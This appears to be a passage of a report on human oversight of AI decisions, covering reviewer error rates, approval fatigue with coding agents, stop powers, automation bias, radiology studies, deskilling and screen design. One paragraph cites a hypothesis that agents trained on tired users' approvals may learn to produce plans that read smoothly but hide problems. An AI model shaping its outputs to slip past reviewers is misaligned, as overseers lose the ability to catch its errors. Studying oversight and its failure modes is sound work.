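The last weak point is *r*, the reviewers' error rate. An agency may measure it on a mixture of claims, but the claims routed to reviewers are harder. If *r* is 4% overall but 9% on the routed claims, the cut-off should be 89.5%, and the agency is sending reviewers claims that the model would handle more cheaply. Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the same routed cases. In their test, the model was right on about 93% of the routed days, so reviewers had to exceed that to improve accuracy. *READY or Not* treats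 human review as part of the system under evaluation. The deployer needs to measure the reviewers' error rate as well as the model's.

### From one recommendation to many steps

When a model recommends refusing a claim, the reviewer has one recommendation to judge. An AI agent working on the same claim might look up payroll records, email the claimant for payslips, update the file, draft a letter and issue a payment, and it could request approval for each step. If it takes 15 steps on each of 2,000 claims a month, the six reviewers get 30,000 requests and have 86 seconds for each.

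Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there must approve any transaction an internal agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. The company is moving towards a human on the loop as its trust in the agents grows. The system can flag a transaction that falls outside its scope, and sometimes a second agent decides that a person must review it.

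Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% figure does not prove carelessness. A controlled study of 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

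Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default for many users, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. The study is still strong evidence that people who are asked to approve an action don't always examine it carefully, but the percentages may not apply to a benefits office.

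Many users also turn off requests for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

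*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than trust. It warns that a tool should not take repeated approval as a sign that the user wants similar decisions made automatically in future.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of requests is only part of the problem. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, and the reviewer has to remember how they fit together. They also argue that prolonged oversight weakens the skills it requires, and they describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve but contain hidden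 problems.

This is a position paper, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while it is working. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they cannot adapt.

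### Every step, irreversible steps or a power to stop

Deployers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only about steps that are hard to undo, or by letting it act while a person watches. If two of the 15 steps in the benefits example are irreversible, sending the letter and issuing the payment, the first option would have the agent ask only about those two.

| Arrangement | What reaches the reviewers | Time available | Main weakness |
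|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 30,000 requests a month | 86 seconds each | Approval fatigue |
| Approve irreversible steps | 4,000 requests a month | 10.8 minutes each | Errors in earlier steps |
| Watch, with power to stop | A stream of activity | As long as the agent takes | Person may notice too late |

Reviewers who approve every step often have the least information to judge by, even though this approach appears to give them the most control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approval of individual commands is the dominant approach in the products in use, which typically show the raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes give the user more information. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual commands, although they may also reject a safe plan because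 they want something else.

Requiring approval for irreversible steps is the better default for most office work because it leaves time for a real review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends that agents prefer actions people can undo, such as writing a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Reid and colleagues would likewise leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and have a person review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

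A reversible step can cause an irreversible one. If the agent wrongly records back pay as regular income in step three, the refusal letter in step 14 will match the file. A reviewer who sees only the letter and the file has no reason to object, so the review request must also include the payslip.

Missing information should also stop the process. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class fare from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form with a field for each detail, the blank fields prompt the booking agent to have the chatbot ask the contractor. Asking the contractor prevents the error, and nobody has to approve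 the other steps.

Deployers can also use an automated check to pick out the risky steps, as Claude Code now does. In the study with paid testers, this check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Having a supervisor watch an AI agent, with the power to stop it, suits work in which errors build up slowly and people can reverse them, such as sorting incoming documents. It works poorly for payments because if an agent finishes a claim in two minutes, the supervisor has only those two minutes to notice a wrong entry, understand it and act, possibly while other agents are working on other claims.

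The power to stop an agent must also cover everything it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and roll back staged actions. If the agent has delegated work to other agents, shutting it down should shut them down too. This is feasible when one organisation governs every agent, but that organisation has less control when its agents deal with other organisations. For example, once the agency's agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank's system, the supervisor can stop the agent but needs the bank's help to recover the money.

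## How well reviewers catch the machine's errors

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the outcome depends on whether she can tell a wrong output from a right one. The rule for routing cases by confidence used a single figure for her performance, the error rate left after review, which combines the errors she misses with the correct outputs she wrongly changes.

### Errors removed and errors added

The earlier formula for accuracy after review can be restated as an error rate. For a decision with only two possible answers, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

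*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a caseworker catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong in 200 of 1,000 claims, she corrects 100 of them and wrongly overrides 24 of the other 800, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12.4%. If a better machine is wrong in only 50 claims and she works just as carefully, she corrects 25 and wrongly overrides 28 or 29, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 5.35%. Her review makes the results worse whenever the machine's error rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. Here that threshold is about 5.7%.

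An agency can apply this reasoning without knowing *e*. When a decision has two possible answers, review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right and adds errors if fewer than half are. The agency cannot tell which is happening from the number of overrides alone.

The formula also shows that a reviewer can improve on both the machine and her own unaided judgement only if she can tell, in a particular case, which of the two to trust. If she accepts every output, *d* and *f* are zero and the final error rate is the machine's. If she ignores the output and decides each claim herself, with a 10% chance of error whether or not the machine was right, then *d* is 90%, *f* is 10% and the final error rate is her own 10%.

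### What the experiments show on average

The largest body of evidence on this comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of earlier experiments. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for new studies and extracting their results. In the October 2026 run, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35, from 171 results).

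Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread, corrected for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means people working with AI average about 75. A *g* of −0.35 means they average 3.5 points less than people working alone. Researchers can use *g* to pool results on accuracy, speed and quality, but they can't convert it into the *d* and *f* of a particular office.

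The *AutoAnalysis* figures cover only generative AI, such as chatbots that draft text. Its predecessor, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that are closer to a system that classifies benefit claims. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When people chose from a fixed set of options, the second figure was −0.27. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

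The 2024 average combines experiments with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46 against the people), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

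The effect of adding a reviewer therefore depends on what the deployer would do otherwise. An agency that gives its caseworkers a good model can expect them to make fewer errors than before. But if the model already outperforms the caseworkers, having them review its output may lead to more errors than using the model alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the agency can't use the model alone, so the relevant comparison for accuracy is with people working without it.

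In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI was stronger than the people, and smaller gains among crowdworkers than among other participants. Combinations did better on both comparisons when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is relevant to how deployers design the reviewer's task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026 but made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the 2026 comparisons as exploratory because experiments that share one feature often share others.

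The averages warrant caution for other reasons too. The −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight that fit the pattern least well. That comparison also slightly overstates how good the better performer is, because it was picked after the scores were known and luck partly determines who comes out ahead. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The AI agents may have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. More than 90% of the variation in both comparisons reflects differences between results beyond sampling error, so neither average can be used to forecast the result in any one office.

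### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

A person and a machine together do worse than the better of the two alone when the person accepts wrong advice, rejects right advice, or both. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%.

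The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article, cites a review in which wrong machine advice increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. For example, doctors who would have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases without the advice would be wrong in about 25 with it. In the test of coding agents described earlier, *d* was only 13.6%.

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Researchers call the general tendency to reject useful machine advice "algorithm aversion". Selten and colleagues found that police officers tended to follow AI advice when it matched their professional intuition, which suggests how the same person can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. A reviewer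 who relies on intuition this way is unlikely to catch an error that she would have made herself.

### Fair and biased AI in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both failings among hiring and lending professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also borrowed 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to repay.

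The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay generously. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic models also used gender and nationality. They favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore tested how professionals respond to a bias they have been warned about, and responding to a known bias should be easier than noticing a hidden one.

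| Condition | Lending: average repaid per 100 lent | Lending: if they had followed the AI | Hiring: average sums by the person hired | Hiring: if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and AI advice did not improve their choices. They would have done better by following the advice, although the table probably overstates by how much. The researchers trained the models on these same applicants and had no separate test set, so the AI was partly rating applicants whose results were in its training data.

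Accounts of the study differ on how often the professionals followed the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues put the rate at 55% of cases. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that overseers are "just as likely" to follow a fair AI as an unfair one, which a reader could take to mean that they usually followed the AI.

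According to the full report, the professionals followed even the strongest recommendations, those with the widest gap between the two applicants' grades, only 55% of the time. Someone who ignored the grades would agree with the AI about half the time by chance. The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI because they gave little weight to either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in the peer-reviewed version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

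The AI still affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The peer-reviewed paper describes a new bias against women with the generic AI. The full report's detailed analysis is more guarded, attributing only a marginal influence to the AI's gender grades and describing how male professionals switched from favouring women to favouring men.

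The result for nationality is clearer. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was greater among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. The fair AI did not reduce the same bias among German professionals.

Advice with so little influence could have this effect because a slight push in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices, even if no single decision looks suspicious. Human review did not cancel the machine's bias. The professionals' own preferences also counted for as much with AI as without it, so even a fair machine did not cancel their bias.

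In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment were generally positive about using AI at work. They were most willing to use it for analysing data and least willing to let it judge soft qualities, such as how someone performs in an interview. They thought they were better than the AI at assessing individual cases, but the experiment's results do not support this. They also saw it as their job to represent their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They complained that they rarely learned how a decision had turned out, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent their professions, but a reviewer who defers to company policy is unlikely to stop discrimination that the policy tolerates.

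### From the laboratory to the office

An experiment needs a known right answer, such as the number of sums an applicant completed, but an HR officer has no such figure for a person she turned down. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing the unbiased outcome, and that people may reasonably disagree about what is fair in hiring. If the provider built a system around one idea of fairness and the reviewer applies another, the reviewer may see an override as a correction while the provider sees it as an error. For now, according to the paper, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove automation bias.

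The housing claim is easier in this respect, because the scheme's rules determine whether back pay counts. It also differs from the experiments because the caseworker could ask for payslips, which was her main advantage. The Joint Research Centre deliberately limited its models to the information that the professionals saw, so both had the same facts. An experiment in which nobody can ask for more information measures how well people weigh the data they are given. It doesn't test their ability to get missing information, which is the strongest argument for involving them.

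Reviewers can also perform better in the laboratory than they would at work. Participants work for a short session, know they are being tested, and have no queue of waiting claimants. In many experiments the AI makes enough mistakes to keep people alert, as with the hotel reviews, where it got more than a quarter of its answers wrong. A caseworker may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent practical uses of AI. This could bias the results in either direction, so evidence from real workplaces is essential.

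### Radiologists in real hospitals

Much of that evidence concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Radiologists look for clots in a scan made up of hundreds of images, and AI tools flag the scans that seem to show one. The World Economic Forum article relies on a study of more than 32,000 such scans. The article reports that radiologists overrode the AI in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases.

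AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, a radiology news article on an earlier presentation of the results, reports that the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans. Experts reviewed these disagreements and judged the radiologist right in 545 (77%) and the AI right in 163. That is well below the figure of nine in ten, which seems to come from the later published version.

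Both figures are well above one half, so the radiologists removed more errors than they added. On the earlier counts, they corrected 545 of the AI's errors and made 163 that it had avoided, a net gain of 382 scans, or about 12 in every 1,000. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that in 15% of confirmed cases the radiologists found clots that the software had missed. Those patients could have gone untreated if their doctors had relied on the AI alone.

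The study still doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because when the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, there was no disagreement to examine. "Overrode" may also be too strong a word, because a radiologist reads the whole scan and can reach a different conclusion without trying to check the AI. That reading is closer to a second full examination than to approving a recommendation, and a caseworker with four minutes for a claim does not review it as thoroughly.

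*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, compared the errors made by the AI alone, by radiologists alone and by the two together. The AI made 43 errors and the radiologists made 29. Together they made 7, which is 84% fewer than the AI alone and 76% fewer than the radiologists alone.

The types of error help explain this. Of the AI's 43 errors, 36 were false alarms, while 17 of the radiologists' 29 errors were missed clots. A radiologist can often recognise a false alarm by looking at the spot the AI marked, and the marks can also help her find clots she would have missed. Review works best when the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes.

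Radiologists are not always more accurate than AI, though. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers compared an AI tool's output with the original radiology reports for 3,316 patients. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and reported 9 that weren't there, while the AI missed 23 and reported 2 that weren't there. These counts imply that when the two disagreed, the AI was right nearly three times out of four, almost the reverse of the result in the larger study. A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists will be right to override an AI just because radiologists elsewhere were. Even in this study, the radiologists found clots that the AI missed, so a careful reviewer could still catch some of its errors.

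The studies above each observed reviewers at a single point in time, but Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans as an American health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites. When the tool found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off.

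The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was reliable, or that they had stopped questioning it. Agreement rates alone can't show which. If 10% of the alerts were false, rejecting 12% could be close to ideal. If 20% were false, radiologists who rejected 12% must have accepted at least 8% of all alerts in error. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the rollout, which is reassuring, but death rates are an imprecise measure of diagnostic errors, and the study does not yet isolate the tool's effect.

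The differences between radiologists are harder to explain as good judgement. Even after five years, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, some were rejecting too many or others were accepting too many. A patient's diagnosis may depend partly on which radiologist reads the scan. An office average for *d* and *f* may also describe few of the people who work there.

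Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see more detail, a rough measure of their engagement. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely did it and among those who did it for nearly half. The researchers suggest that the least engaged were bypassing the tool while the most engaged were checking it closely. A deployer that looks only at the agreement rate can't tell these two groups apart.

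Later scans give some evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the later scan in 54% of cases. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared real clots before the second scan. Only 3.8% of patients had such a follow-up, and they are unlikely to be typical.

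### Skills that reviewers stop using

Reviewers who are good at catching errors may get worse at it over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people struggle to stay alert while watching a system that seldom goes wrong, and they lose skills they rarely practise. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual ones, which demand more skill than the everyday work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

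She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually operated it by hand, which gave them skills their successors would never have a chance to develop. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who spent ten years assessing claims may recognise back pay at a glance, while someone who has only ever approved recommendations may not know what to look for.

Researchers have recently begun to measure the loss of skill among people who work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma,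 a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors were experienced, so the decline can't be explained by beginners failing to learn. Lost skill may not explain all of it either, because the researchers did not assign examinations at random and the patients or workload may have changed. The study also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is related to catching an AI's mistakes but is not the same task.

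*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more of the practice problems, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. New caseworkers differ from students, but they also have to learn by working through cases. An agency that gives them the machine's answers from their first day may be training reviewers who can't work without the machine.

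Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses can't show how common such losses are, because the experiments they pool measure performance only at the time of the task. Even a moderate decline could cause review to add more errors than it removes. Suppose the machine is wrong in 8% of claims, and the caseworkers again catch half of its errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs. Review then lowers the error rate to about 6.8%. If the share of errors they catch later drops to 30% and nothing else changes, the error rate after review is about 8.4%, compared with 8% for the machine alone.

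## Designing the reviewer's task and screen

How many errors a caseworker catches depends partly on what her screen shows, in what order, and what she must do before closing a claim. The deployer can change all of this. ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, divides the design work into four activities: studying the context of use (the users, their tasks, equipment and surroundings), specifying what users need, producing designs, and evaluating the designs with users. Designers often have to return to an earlier activity because testing shows that they misunderstood the work.

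In the benefits agency, one cycle for claims with conflicting income records might look like this:

| Activity | What the design team does | Change to the screen | Change to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the context of use | Watches caseworkers and sees them search a second system for payslips | Payslips open beside the recommendation | Caseworkers may pause a claim while they wait for documents |
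| Specify needs | Establishes that caseworkers must be able to tell back pay from regular pay | A note explains that the payroll feed does not separate the two | Training covers what the feed leaves out |
| Produce designs | Drafts one screen that shows the recommendation at once and one that hides it until the caseworker has entered her own view | Two versions to compare | Managers allow time for each version |
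| Evaluate with users | Has caseworkers decide past claims on both screens, some with planted errors | The team keeps the version that leads to better decisions | Managers base the daily target on the time that review took |

Changing the reviewer's job matters as much as changing the screen. A caseworker whose manager expects a decision in four minutes won't have time to use a panel that shows payslips.

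### Studying the work first

A product can impress people in a demonstration and still not fit the work. A doctor writing in Psychiatric Times (2026) describes watching a start-up present a dashboard with colour-coded alerts for high-risk patients. During the doctor's residency, a nurse swiped away the same type of dashboard without looking at it, because she had four deteriorating patients and a fifth refusing medication. This is one anecdote, but an observer could have noticed the problem in a single shift, and better-looking alerts would not have solved it.

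Studying the context also shows what reviewers know that the model doesn't. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers increased profits more, compared with the AI's recommendations alone, when they collected and used more soft information, knowledge that is hard to put into standard data fields. For example, an officer might learn on a visit that a shop is about to lose its main customer. She needs time to make the visit and a place on the screen to record what she learned. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), the experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, also found that contextual information improved performance, while AI predictions made no difference on average.

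### What reviewers asked for

Designers can find out what reviewers need by having them try the task and then draw their own screen, a method known as co-design. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people experienced in marking student work, half in computer science and half in psychology. An AI system had marked two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they needed, and in a second session each group of three made a paper mock-up of a screen.

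Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old marking habits. In the discussions, participants wanted:

- a clear idea of their role and responsibilities;
- insight into the AI's abilities and how it reached its marks;
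- a meaningful contribution to the result;
- contact with colleagues, and with an AI they could talk to like one.

Their mock-ups included filters for unusual or borderline answers, confidence scores, progress bars and reminders to take a break. One group added a board for sharing funny answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of job design to produce 12 points for designers to consider.

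Some of the ideas would not suit a benefits office. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that users would not go back to marking everything. That suits someone supervising a whole batch, but a caseworker in the loop has to decide each claim. One participant found it more satisfying to save students from failing than to take marks away. A reviewer with the same preference would correct harsh errors and leave generous ones. Some participants also wanted to share responsibility with a human-like AI, which Faas and colleagues warn could lead to bias and over-reliance.

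Nobody tested the mock-ups, so it is unclear whether any of these features would help reviewers catch more errors or make the job more satisfying. The workshops show only what 12 people wanted after one short attempt at the task. None of the groups consisted of people who regularly oversee AI, and the boredom participants reported could get worse over months of real work.

### Judging the case before seeing the answer

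A caseworker who sees the machine's recommendation to refuse before she opens the file may anchor on it and stay close to it in her own assessment. If she has to commit to a view first, she has a specific disagreement to resolve when the recommendation conflicts with hers. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt habitual acceptance and make the person think about the case.

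Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

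| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people using them still did worse on those questions than participants who had no AI. The designs did not significantly change overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% without them. This rough inference suggests that the designs led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

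The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Making reviewers click a button to see the recommendation might therefore work as well as making them reach a full judgement of their own first, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently. The ordinary designs averaged 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because effective designs are unpleasant to use, or because people who trust an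 AI both enjoy using it and follow its mistakes. Either way, a deployer that chooses the screen with the highest satisfaction score may choose one on which reviewers miss more errors.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11% of the time with the forcing designs and 2% without them. For people low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking just the ingredient.

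### What later tests add

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that forcing designs of this kind still explain only the machine's decision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested one way to address this with 192 participants, using questions that an older version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, much like the result with the meals.

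Forcing designs don't always help, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing designs may even make automation bias worse. A design that worked in an online experiment may therefore not work for a deployer's own reviewers.

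The order in which reviewers judge a case and see the AI's recommendation also needs testing. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better if they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, either before or after giving their own verdict. Incorrect support affected their judgements, which is a reason to record a reviewer's own view before she sees the AI's recommendation.

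A reviewer who makes a first judgement on her own can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the classification, the reasons were fairly evenly divided: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgement, or the reason was other or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Recording both judgements and the reason for any change at least lets a manager tell whether the reviewer took a second look or was just reassured by the AI.

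The machine can also give the first opinion and a person the second. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared this arrangement with two human readers. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. But when the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Reviewers who are suitably sceptical of a machine can still get worse results if it makes too many errors.

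### Reasons, evidence and escalation

Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer overrides the recommendation, which makes approval the easier choice, especially late in the day. Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that people should record reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it. His example is the US state of Virginia, where a risk tool recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. Judges had to give written reasons for sentences outside the official guidelines, but they could follow or ignore the tool's recommendation and stay within the guidelines, so neither choice required a reason. They gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern became visible only in later statistics, and nobody could check the reasons for individual choices.

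Lumbroso does not claim that requiring reasons would have reduced the disparity, and he warns that people can invent a justification after they have decided. He proposes that each record include the condition under which the decision would have gone the other way. An auditor learns little from "Income above limit", since the caseworker could have copied it from the screen. A colleague can check a fuller reason against the payslip, such as "Refused because the payslip shows €1,400 of regular pay; would award if at least €200 were back pay". The proposal comes from work on AI agents, which an auditor can run again with altered facts. Because an auditor can't do this with a caseworker, the check would cover only whether her reason matches the evidence.

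The wording on the screen can also affect how carefully people check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling people about possible system errors made them check the information more thoroughly, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants. A note about back pay would therefore probably do more to make the caseworker check carefully than a banner telling her that she is responsible.

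Placing the source evidence beside the output makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If the payslip opens next to the refusal, the caseworker can compare the two in seconds.

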